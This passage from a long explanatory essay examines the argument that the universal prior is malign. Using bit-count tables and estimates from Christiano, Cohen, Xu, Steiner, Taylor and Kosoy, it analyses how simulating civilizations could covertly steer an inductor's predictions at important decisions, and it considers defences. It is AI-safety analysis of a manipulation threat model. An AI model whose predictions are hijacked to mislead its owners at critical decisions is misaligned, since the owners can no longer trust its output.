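| 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | 50 per cent | 1 in 2,048 |
| 1,048,576 | certain | 0.1 per cent | 1 in 1,025 |

Simulators that specialize have far more weight than they need at the inductors they target, so they have less influence overall. So if a single civilization holds most of the simulators' weight, the owners of a typical inductor are better off on average when that civilization specializes, although the few whose inductors it targets lose almost all control of their decision.

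Christiano replied that simulators can choose their targets from all the important predictions. If the programs they control have more total weight than all the programs that pick out an important prediction directly, the simulators control every important prediction. If their programs have less total weight, they might still control a few, but he agreed that these would be a tiny fraction unless the two totals were very close.

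In the simple model, this depends on whether R is larger than N. If it is, simulators can target every inductor and still outweigh the intended model at each, so they have no reason to leave any out. If R is much smaller than N, their average influence on an inductor can't exceed R/N, which is less than 0.1 per cent in the last example. Their influence on people with an unusually valuable decision can be well above this average, because simulators who have to specialize will choose the targets with the highest v × R.

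## Cohen and Christiano's count of the bits

The simulators' weight at one inductor depends on their universe, their channel, whether they make an attempt, and how much of their weight they give to that target. We can combine all four by expressing each in bits. If t is the probability that the simulators try and s is the share they give to the target, the *effective length* of their hypothesis for that target is

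bits for their universe + bits for the output channel + log₂(1/t) + log₂(1/s)

The length of the intended model is

bits for the target's universe + bits for locating and reading the sensor

The side with the smaller total has more weight. The formula assumes that the simulators copy the record perfectly, so any guesses about the observation format would add to their total.

In the example of the camera in the universe with 2^100 places, suppose that universe's laws take 80 bits to specify. The simulators give one part in 2^40 of their attention to that universe and divide that share among its 2^30 suitable targets. These other numbers are invented too.

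| Simulators | Bits | Intended model | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of their universe | 50 | Laws of the camera's universe | 80 |
| Output channel | 20 | Location of the camera | 100 |
| One civilization in 1,024 tries | 10 | | |
| Share given to the camera | 70 | | |
| Total | 150 | Total | 180 |

The simulators are 30 bits ahead, so they have about a billion times as much weight at this camera as the intended model.

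### Why a choice adds bits that no program contains

The text of the simulators' program takes up only 70 of the 150 bits because it specifies just the laws and the output channel. The inhabitants choose the camera themselves.

The choice still reduces their weight, because the prior contains many programs and histories of this kind. The camera's data rule out most of them, since their inhabitants either never try to manipulate the prior or write some other inductor's record. Only one part in 2^80 of the original weight remains, which equals the weight of a single program that is 80 bits longer and always prints the camera's record.

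Christiano describes guesses about the output channel similarly. The inhabitants guess at random, and the hypothesis needs enough extra bits to pick out the worlds where they guess right.

The camera's share depends on how the simulators compare targets. Suppose they weight each target by the prior weight of its intended model, and that 2^70 targets have intended models of 180 bits each. Together those models have 2^(−110) of the prior, so the camera's share is 2^(−180) / 2^(−110) = 2^(−70). The 70 bits in the table are therefore the intended model's 180 bits minus an anthropic update of 110 bits.

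The simulators' total is then 80 + 180 − 110 = 150 bits, which is 30 fewer than the intended model's 180. Their total is smaller whenever the anthropic update exceeds the 80 bits needed for simulators who try and control a channel, however long the intended model is. If another camera took 1,000 bits to specify, its share would take 890 bits and the simulators would still be 30 bits ahead. Being hard to specify therefore doesn't make a sensor safer, as long as the simulators weight their targets in this way.

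### Describing importance without simulators

Simulators save bits by looking only at important data. But if importance has a short description, a program might use that description directly, without the simulators. A commenter raised this objection in 2018 under a post that tried to clarify Christiano's argument.

The post considers a string S that people want to predict and a string S′ that begins the same way but continues falsely. The commenter doubted that any agent could give S′ nearly as much weight as S. To produce S′, a program would have to specify both an agent capable of the deception and the shared beginning as its target. This seemed to require all the information needed for S, plus the information needed for the agent.

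A defender of Christiano's argument replied that the intended model also has to specify a universe that can support life, so those bits cancel out. Given enough time, life will spread through such a universe and control many of its features. Its inhabitants can then choose at random among the strings they want to influence. If one string in a quadrillion is important, they save about 50 bits.

The commenter agreed that this greatly reduced the extra complexity, but also objected that if S is much more useful to predict than its complexity would suggest, there should be a simple reason, which should provide a way to compute S without any agents. The post's author accepted that some programs would promote S this way, but replied that most of S's weight would then come from programs that look for important strings. The author couldn't tell whether S or S′ would end up with more weight.

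The defender then asked how many bits it takes to say that people's predictions about S, made with the universal prior P, are very important. A program that wrote out P in full would have to choose one language among many, which the defender thought would already make it too long. The program would instead have to refer to whatever prior people use in the world that contains S. The alternative is to name a feature of a universe that life can control, and add the bits for the fraction of such features that life decides to use. If life uses one in 1,000 of them, that adds ten bits. The defender thought the description of importance was fairly unlikely to be shorter than this alternative, but added, "Of course it might."

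The commenter also argued that important strings must come from simple processes, since a complicated process occurs rarely and is less useful to predict. The defender answered that a camera guiding a robot's decisions is no simpler to describe than any other place on Earth. This seems right, since a seismometer under a nuclear power station takes about as long to describe as one under an empty field, although far more depends on it.

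In another discussion that year, Christiano conceded that the best honest hypothesis would probably also be something like "find important strings that someone is predicting with the universal prior", but he thought it would need a very short way to describe this. In 2021, Cohen tried to estimate how short that description would need to be.

### A program that selects important data

Cohen's program makes what he and Christiano call a *directly programmed anthropic update*. It goes through possible universes, finds the strings that matter to important decisions, and prints one with probability proportional to its weight in the universal prior. This narrows the possibilities as much as the simulators do, but the program contains no one who plans to print a wrong bit. Cohen didn't know how to write such a program, but he presumed it would be fairly short because the concept is simple.

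Christiano had already given a reason to doubt this in his 2016 essay. The program has to describe the universal prior, so it needs an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. He argues that even a simple interpreter is much longer than the simplest universes one can write in the same language.

Cohen replied that the simulators face the same overhead. Advanced life can exist only in a universe with the machinery for very general computation, so he thought that worlds that organize themselves into simple computations should be at least as common as those that organize themselves into simple life. But a universe that could run any program wouldn't necessarily run this one. Simulators would have a reason to write it, while in a lifeless universe it would have to arise by accident or come from the initial conditions. Cohen's reply may remove most of the bits for the interpreter, but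 not those for the instructions it has to run.

Cohen also assumed, for the sake of argument, that the simulators could learn which version of the prior to imitate without needing extra bits. He thought this gave neither side an advantage, because someone could build the direct program on the same version.

### Cohen's estimates

Cohen gave a point estimate and a range for each step the simulators need, and for the direct program.

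| Step | First estimate | Range | Later estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life emerges | 18 | 10–50 | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet begun its output | 18 | 10–30 | 18 | 10–30 |
| The inhabitants guess and control the channel | 40 | 18–150 | 25 | 15–60 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 | 8–35 | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deviate | 5 | 1–12 | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the simulators | 96 | | 81 | |
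| Direct program | 30 | 18–100 | 30 | 18–100 |

Under the first estimates, the direct program is 66 bits shorter, so it has about 7 × 10^19 times as much weight as the simulators. Under the later estimates, it is 51 bits shorter and has about 2 × 10^15 times as much weight.

Cohen revised the third step after Christiano asked whether it meant the simplest channel that an advanced civilization could control with modest resources. Cohen said he might have guessed only one or five bits for some meanings of "controllable". Most of his estimate was for the further requirement that the program turn the inhabitants' signal into bits in the way they expect.

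Each range is Cohen's 50 per cent interval for the estimate he would give after an hour of thinking and writing alone, not for the true value. He didn't know how many bits it takes to get past trivial programs, such as one that prints zeros forever, but he wanted to add the same number to both the first step and the direct program.

Cohen called the ranges fairly correlated, so several of his guesses could be too high or too low together. The low ends of the later ranges add up to 44 bits and the high ends to 187. The direct program's range, 18 to 100 bits, overlaps with the simulators' range. Cohen's point estimates favor the direct program by a wide margin, but he didn't claim to rule out the opposite result.

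The table omits the bits for singling out the camera. Cohen first included them on both sides, then crossed them off. The simulators and the direct program choose from the same list of important strings with the same probabilities, so singling out the camera takes the same number of bits for both. The last term in the formula for effective length therefore cancels, leaving the first three.

The cancellation also holds for simulators who consider only inductors in worlds like their own. They save bits on each inductor they consider, but the simulators who choose our world must then live in a world like ours. Cohen points out that specifying that they live in such a world takes as many bits as they save.

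Christiano's guess of 20 to 30 bits for the simulators' starting weight covers roughly the first four steps. Cohen objected that only simulators who successfully control their output should count, and he later put those four steps at 76 bits. He puts all five at 81 bits, so the anthropic update has to exceed 81 bits before simulators who deviate can outweigh the intended model. Xu's guesses for importance and the machine provide only 30 to 40 bits. The rest would have to come from ignoring all the places where no inductor has a sensor.

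### The decision to try

The last two steps together take 20 bits, so Cohen was assuming that only about one civilization in a million tries to manipulate an inductor. Christiano found this surprisingly low but not totally indefensible, since the number depends on how many resources the attempt takes. Before Cohen gave his estimates, Christiano had called the comparison a "blow-out" in the simulators' favor. He was mainly unsure whether any sophisticated civilization would be motivated to try.

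Christiano also didn't see why Cohen separated the two decisions, since a civilization that imitates important data presumably plans to deviate later. Cohen separated them because some civilizations might believe they will stop existing if their world prints a wrong bit. His estimate of five bits implies that for every civilization that tries to influence a prediction, 31 others control their output only to survive.

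The fifth step affects the inductor differently from the others because civilizations that imitate the inductor's data and never deviate still predict correctly, which helps limit the harm. Suppose the simulators have all the remaining weight, but only one in 32 of them by weight deviates at the decision. The inductor then gives the wrong bit a probability of about 3 per cent. That would stop a project whose owners cancel it at a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but it wouldn't change a decision based only on which outcome is more probable.

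If Christiano is right that the two decisions belong together, the fifth step disappears and the later total falls from 81 bits to 76, which still leaves the direct program 46 bits ahead. Even if every civilization decided to try, the direct program would stay ahead, because the first three steps alone take 61 bits.

### Searching for patterns that simulators build

Christiano's main reply was that a program could also search for the simulators. It would scan many possible worlds for a pattern that a civilization could engineer, then print the string it found there. This search would replace Cohen's first three steps. The program wouldn't need to specify one world in which life emerges, or a time when the output begins, because it would keep looking until it found the pattern.

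The pattern could be almost anything that simulators can arrange and a program can describe briefly. Christiano suggested the sequence that appears most often, the one in the highest-energy experiments, or the strangest thing by some other measure. He thought it extremely likely that such a pattern would be easier to specify than an important predictor. For any version of Cohen's program, he expected to find an obviously simpler one that looks for something simulators could build.

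The search could also remove most of the 15 bits for deciding to imitate important data. If a pattern almost never occurs unless somebody wants a program to find it, the search skips civilizations that don't try, so their number no longer matters.

Cohen agreed that replacing the first three steps with a search would save a lot. But he pointed out that the program would have more to do after it found a pattern. It would have to interpret a physical object as a string of bits, and if several civilizations had built beacons, it would need a rule for combining them or choosing one.

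He also doubted that a search for beacons was much simpler than a search for important predictors, since both probably lead to worlds with intelligent life. His "very preliminary first take" was that the two searches differ in length by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

Cohen added that a narrower category can have a shorter description. Every prime number has fewer than six factors, but "find the primes" is probably a simpler instruction than "find the numbers with fewer than six factors". Important predictors could likewise be easier to specify than engineered patterns, even if worlds with important predictors were only a small part of the worlds with engineered patterns.

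We can put these guesses into Cohen's table. The direct program takes 30 bits. Suppose the search for engineered patterns is equally long, or 8 or 15 bits shorter. The simulators still need 5 bits for the decision to deviate, and may also need the 15 bits for the decision to imitate important data.

| Length of the search for patterns | Simulators' total with the 15 bits | Simulators' total without them |
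|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 50 | 35 |
| 22 bits | 42 | 27 |
| 15 bits | 35 | 20 |

The direct program's lead falls from 51 bits to between 5 and 20 if the simulators need the 15 bits. If they don't, the result ranges from a 5-bit lead for the direct program to a 10-bit lead for the simulators, which is close to a tie given how rough these guesses are.

It therefore matters whether the pattern shows that someone meant it to be found. The most common sequence in a universe is easy to describe, but it might come from crystals or empty space, so a search for it would often find nothing that simulators had made. An elaborate starting signal would almost never occur by accident, but a program needs more bits to describe it. Christiano needs a pattern that is both simple and deliberate. Civilizations could help by agreeing on the simplest pattern that nature doesn't produce, but nobody has shown how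 many bits a program would need to describe it.

### Bytes for a universe against a megabyte of data

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the simulators a much larger margin. It compares the 10 to 1,000 bytes for their universe and channel with the megabyte or more of information behind an important decision. Xu says that after the inductor takes that information into account, only programs of at least a million bytes remain. The simulators' universe uses a small part of that length, and the rest can specify further properties that make its inhabitants more likely to want to influence this particular decision.

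A commenter objected that this compares a program with raw data. In an orderly universe, the true explanation is much shorter than the observations, and the simulators have to compete with that explanation. The commenter saw two ways for the simulators to make up for the 10 to 1,000 bytes. They could find the data by the importance of the decision, without specifying where the data is, or they could value our universe for its own sake and give it more attention than others. If the second advantage outweighed the simulators' own complexity, the commenter thought it would amount to an argument that we live in a simulation.

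Xu answered that the megabyte is the *K-complexity* of the data, the length of the shortest program that prints them. Xu also didn't find it helpful to think of simulators as competing with the true explanation. Xu compared this to making two ways of printing "Hello, world!" compete when one of them runs the other.

This answers the complaint about raw data, but it makes the megabyte less useful as a measure of the simulators' advantage. If no program shorter than a megabyte prints the record, simulators with a universe and channel of 16 bytes would still need nearly eight million more bits to produce it. Some of those bits might describe random noise in the sensor, which the intended model also has to describe. Others would single out this target, just as the intended model has to single out the sensor. We therefore can't tell from the megabyte which total is smaller.

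Another commenter under the essay concluded that the complexity of the Earth and the importance of the decision should cancel, because the simulators need both in order to choose their strings. That leaves the anthropic update to be weighed against the bits for the simulators' universe and channel, as in Cohen's accounting. The commenter also thought that the update would shrink to zero for a very long record, because the record's content would be correlated with its owners' choice of language, but this seems mistaken. If half the possible targets, by weight, use an unsuitable language, simulators who ignore them can double the weight they give to each of the others, and that weight remains doubled after ten billion bits of data.

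## A hundred civilizations aiming at one decision

Cohen's totals treat the simulators as if they all wanted the same thing. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers the objection that they wouldn't. If many civilizations with different preferences try to influence a decision, about as many should push it one way as the other, so their efforts would cancel out. The civilizations can work this out too, so they would expect to achieve almost nothing and wouldn't try.

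Suppose that 100 civilizations each have ten times as much weight as the intended model at some inductor. The next bit will be 1 if a project ends in disaster. Half of the civilizations predict 1 and half predict 0, while the intended model predicts 0 with certainty. The inductor then gives disaster a probability of 500/1,001, or about 50 per cent, so the civilizations' opposing predictions don't restore the correct one. If the inductor's owners abandon any project with a disaster risk of 1 per cent or more, the civilizations that wanted to stop this one succeed.

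Wei Dai makes a related point in the reply that *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes. People in Predictoria should expect interference in many directions, and would have good reason to study how those directions are distributed instead of assuming they cancel out.

An exact balance is also unlikely. If 100 civilizations with equal weight chose sides by tossing coins, they would split evenly only about 8 per cent of the time. On some decisions, nearly all of them would take the same side. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, gave the example of a bomb that destroys a universe if an ideal inductor outputs a 1. Civilizations that want something from that universe would mostly choose 0, whatever else they disagree about. Steiner allows that some might choose 1, for example because they would find the explosion funny.

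### Unequal weights and different interests

Xu replies that one simple universe may have most of the influence over any given version of the prior, because each extra bit in a universe's description halves its weight. If its description is ten bits shorter than those of 99 rivals, it has 1,024 times as much weight as each of them and 91 per cent of the total. But if the number of universes with willing simulators doubles with each extra bit, about a thousand will have descriptions ten bits longer, and together they will have as much weight as the simplest one.

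Xu also wonders whether the leading civilization could take over other universes and use them to influence the prior. This might have a strong effect or none at all. A captured universe whose description is 30 bits longer would add only about a billionth to the leader's weight.

Civilizations with different values also care about different decisions, so Xu thinks that few of them may be both simple enough to matter and interested in any particular decision. This seems right for narrow decisions, such as whether to disturb the life on one planet, but less likely for decisions about what to do with a whole universe. Xu mentions Christiano's extreme case, in which a desperate humanity uses the universal prior to construct a goal that will control the entire future. Nearly every civilization would want to supply that goal.

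Phil Goetz expected conflict even within a single universe. He argued that people care most about the values that distinguish them from their neighbors, so the likely result was "an intergalactic war over what string to output". Xu thought the exponential fall in weight and the possibility of trade made such a war unlikely. The fall in weight doesn't make war less likely here, since all the factions live in the same program. But they can talk to each other, and they have a strong reason to settle, because if one faction changes a single bit of the record, the string becomes useless to everybody.

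### Acting at one decision in a hundred

Even if 100 universes with different preferences always have equal influence, Xu thinks each could act with a probability of 1 per cent. Each would then get a hundredth of the resources on average, which may be worthwhile if the resources are vast.

If each of the hundred civilizations independently acts with probability 1 per cent, the probability that nobody acts is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent. The probability that exactly one acts is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99^99, which is also 37 per cent. That leaves 26 per cent for two or more. Any probability other than 1 per cent would make it less likely that exactly one acts.

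| Probability that each acts | Nobody acts | Exactly one acts | Two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 61 per cent | 30 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 37 per cent | 37 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 13 per cent | 27 per cent | 60 per cent |

If each civilization chose its decisions by a coin toss inside its universe, the rivals' aims would still conflict, because the inductor adds up the weight of every history. All 100 civilizations would influence every decision, each with a hundredth of its usual weight. To avoid this, each civilization needs a fixed rule that selects the same decisions in every history, such as a calculation on each target's record that gives "act" for one record in a hundred.

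A shared lottery avoids collisions. Suppose all the civilizations list themselves in the same order and use the same calculation to turn each record into a number from 1 to 100. If only the civilization at that position in the list acts, each has 1 per cent of the decisions to itself. With independent 1-in-100 draws, each would act alone at only 0.37 per cent of decisions.

Each civilization could gain influence by acting out of turn, and nobody can catch it cheating. If each has ten times the weight of the intended model, one that waits for its turn gets 91 per cent of the posterior at one decision in a hundred, or 0.9 per cent averaged over all decisions. If it acts at every decision while the others wait for their turns, its average rises to about 48 per cent.

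Xu expects them not to cheat, for the reasons behind *functional decision theory*, under which an agent should choose as if it were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. If all 100 civilizations cheated, each would have an average influence of about 1 per cent, hardly more than it gets from the lottery, and would have to prepare records for 100 times as many decisions. This is a good reason not to cheat if the civilizations reason alike. But a single civilization that reasoned differently could take nearly half the influence at almost every decision.

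### Bargains without communication

In Christiano's story, the simulators may have such a large advantage over the intended model that they are mostly competing with each other. He thinks it reasonably likely that they would then bargain early in their history and use only enough resources to dominate the posterior together.

A standard economic model of contests shows how much they could waste without a bargain. Suppose that control of a decision is worth V, and that 100 equal rivals share it in proportion to their spending. A civilization that spends x while the others spend Y in total gains

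Vx/(x + Y) − x

If a civilization spends x, the others spend Y in total, and the decision is worth V, then the civilization's best choice of x satisfies VY/(x + Y)² = 1. If everyone spends the same amount, Y is 99x, so x is 0.0099V. Together they spend 99 per cent of what the decision is worth, and each gains only 0.0001V after its spending. If they all agreed to spend almost nothing, each would gain nearly 0.01V, about 100 times as much.

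The 100 civilizations still have to beat the intended model, but in the earlier example they outweigh it together by 1,000 to 1. If they agree on one string, they can save most of their resources by acting only occasionally, as a single civilization with that lead can. Here they can toss coins inside their universes to decide whether to act, because they are no longer writing conflicting strings.

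In 2018, Christiano said he expected civilizations to agree to use their influence to serve compromise values, though he called this a minority view. Civilizations could also divide up the decisions. Suppose one civilization values two decisions at 10 and 2, and an equally influential rival values them at 2 and 10. If both compete for both decisions, each gets half the influence over each decision, worth 6 in total. If each targets only the decision it values more, each gets 10.

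To make such a deal without communicating, each civilization has to work out who the others are, what they want and how much weight they have in the inductor's language. They also have to choose the same terms from the many that would leave everyone better off. Wyeth lists this coordination among the obstacles for Adversaria, because computable universes may have difficulty reasoning about each other. If civilizations A and B simulate each other to check that both will keep the deal, they face the same endless nesting that occurs when simulators and an inductor run each other.

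The post *acausal normalcy* suggests that parties with no causal contact write arguments or formal proofs about each other instead of simulating each other. This takes much less computation, and there are ways to do it without an infinite regress. For example, A and B might both follow the rule "keep the deal if I can prove that we both will". If such a proof exists, both keep the deal. By *Löb's theorem*, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Here S is "both keep the deal", so A and B can both prove it.

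This works for two short programs that know each other's rules exactly. Simulators would have to prove that a civilization they know only from theory follows such a rule, and even then they wouldn't know which terms to choose. A bargain is therefore most plausible when a few simple universes have most of the weight, because the simulators in each would have only a few partners to identify.

### Avoiding the obvious choice

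Without a bargain, the most valuable target may not be the best one for a civilization to choose. Suppose simulators far outweigh the intended model, all civilizations have equal weight, and those that choose the same target share its value equally. One decision is worth 10 and another is worth 3. If three civilizations already target the first, a fourth would get 2.5 by joining them but 3 by targeting the second. With many civilizations, a target worth ten times as much would attract about ten times as many. Competition can therefore lead simulators to target decisions that a single civilization, dividing its weight among targets, would have ignored.

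When choosing an output channel, Christiano's narrator also considers what other civilizations will try to influence. Civilizations in different universes don't interfere with each other's output, because different programs compute them. But two civilizations at opposite ends of the same Game of Life grid might both want the cell with the shortest description, and if both write to it, they will corrupt each other's strings.

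Suppose two civilizations are each choosing a cell, the best cell has twice as much weight as the next best, and neither gains anything if they choose the same one. If one civilization chooses the heavier cell more than two thirds of the time, the other does better on average by choosing the lighter one. A focal point doesn't help them, because each wants to choose a cell the other doesn't.

### Steiner's count of manipulators and targets

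Steiner began a 2022 post with the opposite worry, that there might be too few simulators. He suspected that in any language there are too many complicated worlds to manipulate and too few simple worlds to manipulate them. One reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* asked for numbers on the same point, namely how many universes full of simulators have programs shorter than a certain length, and how many people use the prior in universes with programs shorter than another. Steiner made some rough estimates, which changed his mind.

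He imagines a person who lives for 80 years and receives 10^7 bits per second through the senses, or about 10^16 bits in total. The Earth contains about 10^51 electrons, so a program that listed their states would be about 10^35 times as long as the data. A program for the whole universe might need only a few hundred bits. It would also need to describe the type of observer and how to read its memories. Steiner allows less than a few thousand bits for a simple computer, or about 10^8 for a human, based on the functional part of human DNA.

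The program also has to pick out one observer from all those of the same type. Steiner expects this to take far more bits than specifying the universe and a simple computer. He counts observers in every branch of a quantum universe, where random events produce versions of the same person with different memories. Picking out one version of a person who had listened to a Geiger counter for a few years would take 10^8 bits.

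| What the program has to specify | Intended model | Simulators |
|---|---|---|
| The universe it computes | A few hundred bits | About the same |
| How to read the data | Up to a few thousand bits for a computer | Probably somewhat fewer |
| The target's universe, if different | None | A few hundred bits |
| The target within its universe | One observer among all of the same type | One observer among those who use the universal prior |

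The number of complicated worlds doesn't matter much, because the intended model also has to specify a complicated world's laws. The simulators need extra bits only to specify their own universe and channel, far fewer than 10^8.

The result depends on how many observers use the prior. If someone uses it only once in the universe, the simulators can find that use almost as soon as they find the universe, and Steiner is confident they would control the prediction. If every similar observer uses it, both sides need the same number of bits to pick one out, and the prediction is probably safe. But Steiner thinks an unusual user, such as the first person to use the prior for a crucial decision, would still be in danger because a short description is enough to identify them.

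Because of the quantum branches, the simulators seem to save fewer bits than this suggests. If the first user also has a vast number of versions with different records, simulators have to choose among those versions too. They save bits only by leaving out observers who never use the prior.

Steiner also assumes that the simulators have unlimited computing power. One commenter objected that a universe with enough usable computing power might need an enormously long description. Steiner answered that a short program can run every possible program a few steps at a time, eventually reaching every step of each one. The commenter replied that this is extremely slow, and that the simulators must finish their computations before their output channel starts. Steiner's answer shows that a short program can contain the computation, but not that the simulators can use the results in time.

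The target in Steiner's scenario has an *oracle*, an imaginary device that gives exact answers from the universal prior. Simulators can't compute those answers, but they can copy the record up to the first question. After that, they can simulate what follows from each possible answer, losing one bit for every bit of the answer. The intended model loses as many bits, because it can't predict the answers either.

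These estimates ignore competition between simulators, because Steiner uses the shortest manipulating program to represent them all. If 100 civilizations were equally simple, the first important user would be an obvious target for all of them. The estimates would still imply that simulators outweigh the intended model, but they wouldn't show which civilization would influence the decision.

Steiner is about 85 per cent confident in the conclusion. He allows that some clever way of writing the laws of physics around an observer might still favor the intended model. He regards the result as mostly a curiosity, since nobody has an oracle, and he doesn't think it matters for AI safety. Practical approximations leave out hypotheses they can't run, and one could learn little about what the simulators want by reasoning about them without running their universe.

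## Inductors that hide or allow for being targeted

The people who build an inductor, like the simulators, can work out what makes it an attractive target, and they can design it accordingly. They might conceal something the simulators need to know, or make the inductor account for possible interference when it predicts.

### Drawing the universal machine from history

Simulators save many bits by considering only inductors whose universal machine suits them. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests preventing this by letting very precise historical data determine the machine. For example, the owners of an inductor might list 1,024 machines and choose one based on exactly when raindrops hit a certain roof. Simulators who couldn't reproduce the rain wouldn't know which machine was chosen. Xu hopes that civilizations would then lose interest in the decision, since none of them could count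 on a large advantage.

Suppose each civilization's universe has a short description in only one of the 1,024 machines. The inductor has one chance in 1,024 of using that machine, so influencing it is worth 1,024 times less to the civilization on average. If the civilization weights its targets by what it expects to gain, it gives this inductor ten bits less weight. The machine drawn will favor some civilization, but that civilization didn't know this in advance and gave the inductor as little weight as the others did. Choosing at random among 2^k machines can therefore remove up to k bits of the simulators' advantage.

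It removes fewer if the machines are too similar. In the next table, a universe's description is shortest in one of the 1,024 machines and longer in the rest, while the intended model's description is the same length in all of them. The second column compares the universe's average weight across the machines with its weight in the machine where its description is shortest.

| Extra bits in the other 1,023 machines | Bits removed from the simulators' advantage |
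|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 |

Tossing a coin between ordinary Python and Xu's perverse version of it would achieve almost nothing, because the perverse version's wrapper lengthens the simulators' program and the intended model equally. The owners also need every machine on the list to allow a fairly short description of their own universe, because the bound on the inductor's total error grows with the length of the intended model.

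Whether the simulators stop targeting the inductor depends on their other targets. In the earlier example of unequal targets, simulators gave weight to a target only if its score, the product of its value and its weight ratio, exceeded a threshold of 4. A choice among 32 machines would reduce a score of 100 to about 3.1, but the simulators would leave that target out only if they had enough other targets to keep the threshold at 4. If they had no better use for their weight, they would still give some of it to this target.

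Xu points out that the proposal assumes precise histories are hard to simulate, which may not be true in every universe. Another weakness is that simulators usually need the camera's exact history anyway to copy its billion-bit record, and they can learn from that history which machine the camera's owners chose. The proposal therefore protects an inductor more if it reasons only roughly about simulators, since simulators might influence such an inductor without an exact history.

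True randomness would stop simulators from predicting the machine, but the owners also have to keep the result out of the inductor's data. If ten quantum coin tosses choose the machine and the camera films them, simulators can compute all 1,024 outcomes, and each civilization can write only the record in which its own machine comes up. The intended model cannot predict the tosses, so it loses ten bits, which cancels the ten bits the civilization lost. If the tosses stay out of the record, the intended model doesn't lose those bits and the owners keep their protection.

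The proposal also assumes that simulators in different universes can't coordinate. Suppose there are 1,024 civilizations, each favored by a different machine, and 1,024 decisions, each of interest to a different civilization. Every inductor draws its machine separately. A civilization acting alone has a 1 in 1,024 chance that the inductor at the one decision it cares about will draw the machine that favors it. If all the civilizations agree to help each other, the one favored at each decision will write the string that the interested civilization wants. Each civilization loses ten bits at each decision by spreading its weight over all 1,024, but one that started 20 bits ahead of the intended model is still ten bits ahead.

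### An inductor that assumes someone is using it

An inductor could itself make the anthropic update instead of hiding from simulators. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor considers a case where people give an inductor a sensor record and ask it to predict what a person in a sealed room will say after thinking for a year. Solomonoff induction can't make the update, but Taylor suggests that a "naturalized" version, which treats itself as a physical system inside the universe it predicts, might be able to.

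The effect would be large in the camera example, where, by an invented count, the intended model took 180 bits and the simulators' hypothesis took 150. The anthropic update was worth 110 bits, so if the inductor considers only data that inductors receive for important decisions, the intended model needs only 70 bits and leads by 80. The simulators then gain little by writing a record on some cell in a simple universe.

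But simulators can respond by building inductors. Taylor imagines civilizations that devote part of their resources to guessing plausible records. They build real naturalized inductors and feed each one a guessed record followed by bits the civilization chooses, such as a manipulative message. An inductor that predicts from what usually comes next for inductors with its record has to count these decoys too.

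Suppose civilizations build 2^40 decoys, about a trillion, and can narrow the record down to 2^30 equally likely possibilities. About 1,024 decoys will then receive the right record. If the original inductor gives each of them the same weight as itself, it will assign the message a probability of 99.9 per cent. These civilizations can live in the same universe as their target, where they already know the laws of physics. Their influence depends on how many decoys they can build, and they don't need a simple universe or a short output channel.

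An inductor might be able to ignore decoys that exist only in a simulation. Taylor answers that civilizations could use a few of their many galaxies to build what she calls zoos, real planets that resemble the target's. Tiny machines hidden there could influence what the person in the sealed room says. Aliens would then control most physical copies of the situation.

Taylor next considers weighting inductors by how much of the universe their decisions affect. The inhabitants of a natural Earth may settle many star systems, while those in a zoo have only what their keepers allow them, so even a million zoos might count for little. But the designers would have to know in advance which parts of the universe matter. For example, if the designers measured influence by volume, the keepers could give every zoo a huge region of worthless empty space. Taylor is pessimistic about getting the measure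 right before being able to do induction, and reports that Christiano was too.

A commenter under Taylor's post suggested letting hypotheses refer to the inductor's own source code using almost no extra bits. "Find the place where this code runs" would then be a short instruction, offsetting much of the intended model's disadvantage. The commenter wanted only to bring that model into the same range as the malicious hypotheses. The change wouldn't exclude decoys, because anyone who knew the code could run it in them.

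Penalizing computation might also make an inductor a less attractive target. The *speed prior* adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If the simulators' program needs 10^20 times as many steps as the intended model, its penalty for running time is 66 bits larger. Xu thinks this might let other programs dominate. Taylor doubts this would work, because a short and fast hypothesis could reason abstractly about the chance that the Earth is in a zoo, without running the universe that contains it. One reader objected that such a hypothesis would still need to simulate the aliens to determine what they want the inductor to see. That seems right if the hypothesis has to give their exact message, but a rough idea of what they want could be enough to change a yes-or-no decision.

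### Why simulators would ignore a milkmaid

An inductor's importance can be evidence that it is a target. Kosoy's review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* tells the story of a being who wakes without memories in a world called Bayaria. Seven wizards have summoned her to repair a weakness in the cosmos that is about to let monsters in. They call her the Holy One, and the fate of the world depends on what she does.

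She soon understands Bayaria's laws, but wonders why she is the Holy One instead of a wizard, a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. The laws don't explain this, but her theory of the civilizations that arise in simple universes does. Many of those civilizations would want to simulate a world like hers and would concentrate on her point of view to make her conclude that she is in their simulation.

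To illustrate her reasoning with invented numbers, suppose Bayaria has a million points of view, and the odds are initially 1,000 to 1 against its being a simulation. Suppose also that simulators give 99.9 per cent of their simulated points of view to the Holy One and spread the rest evenly over everyone else.

| Who is reasoning | Chance of this viewpoint in the real Bayaria | Chance of it in a simulation | Resulting odds |
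|---|---|---|---|
| The Holy One | 1 in a million | 99.9 per cent | About 1,000 to 1 for a simulation |
| A milkmaid | 1 in a million | About 1 in a billion | About a million to 1 against |

An inductor and its owners can use the same theory and the same starting odds, calculate correctly, and still disagree about whether they are in a simulation. A commenter asked Kosoy whether she would come to believe the simulators' story herself if she studied the subject long enough, and if not, why a smart machine would. Kosoy answered that the conclusion depends on one's point of view, since simulators have little reason to target a milkmaid. A milkmaid who found some simulation hypothesis convincing might believe in a different kind of simulator. The owners of an inductor therefore can't tell whether it will suspect a simulation by asking whether they suspect one themselves.

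The wizards could make each target less valuable by summoning 1,001 beings, giving each one different data, and following the majority. Simulators would then have to manipulate 501 of them, and splitting their weight that many ways would reduce it by about nine bits for each being. This lowers the rank of each being but doesn't remove the group from the list, because the fate of the world still depends on its vote. Summoning many beings achieves nothing if they all receive the same data, since one string would then work on all of them.

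### What picks out a target without the universal prior

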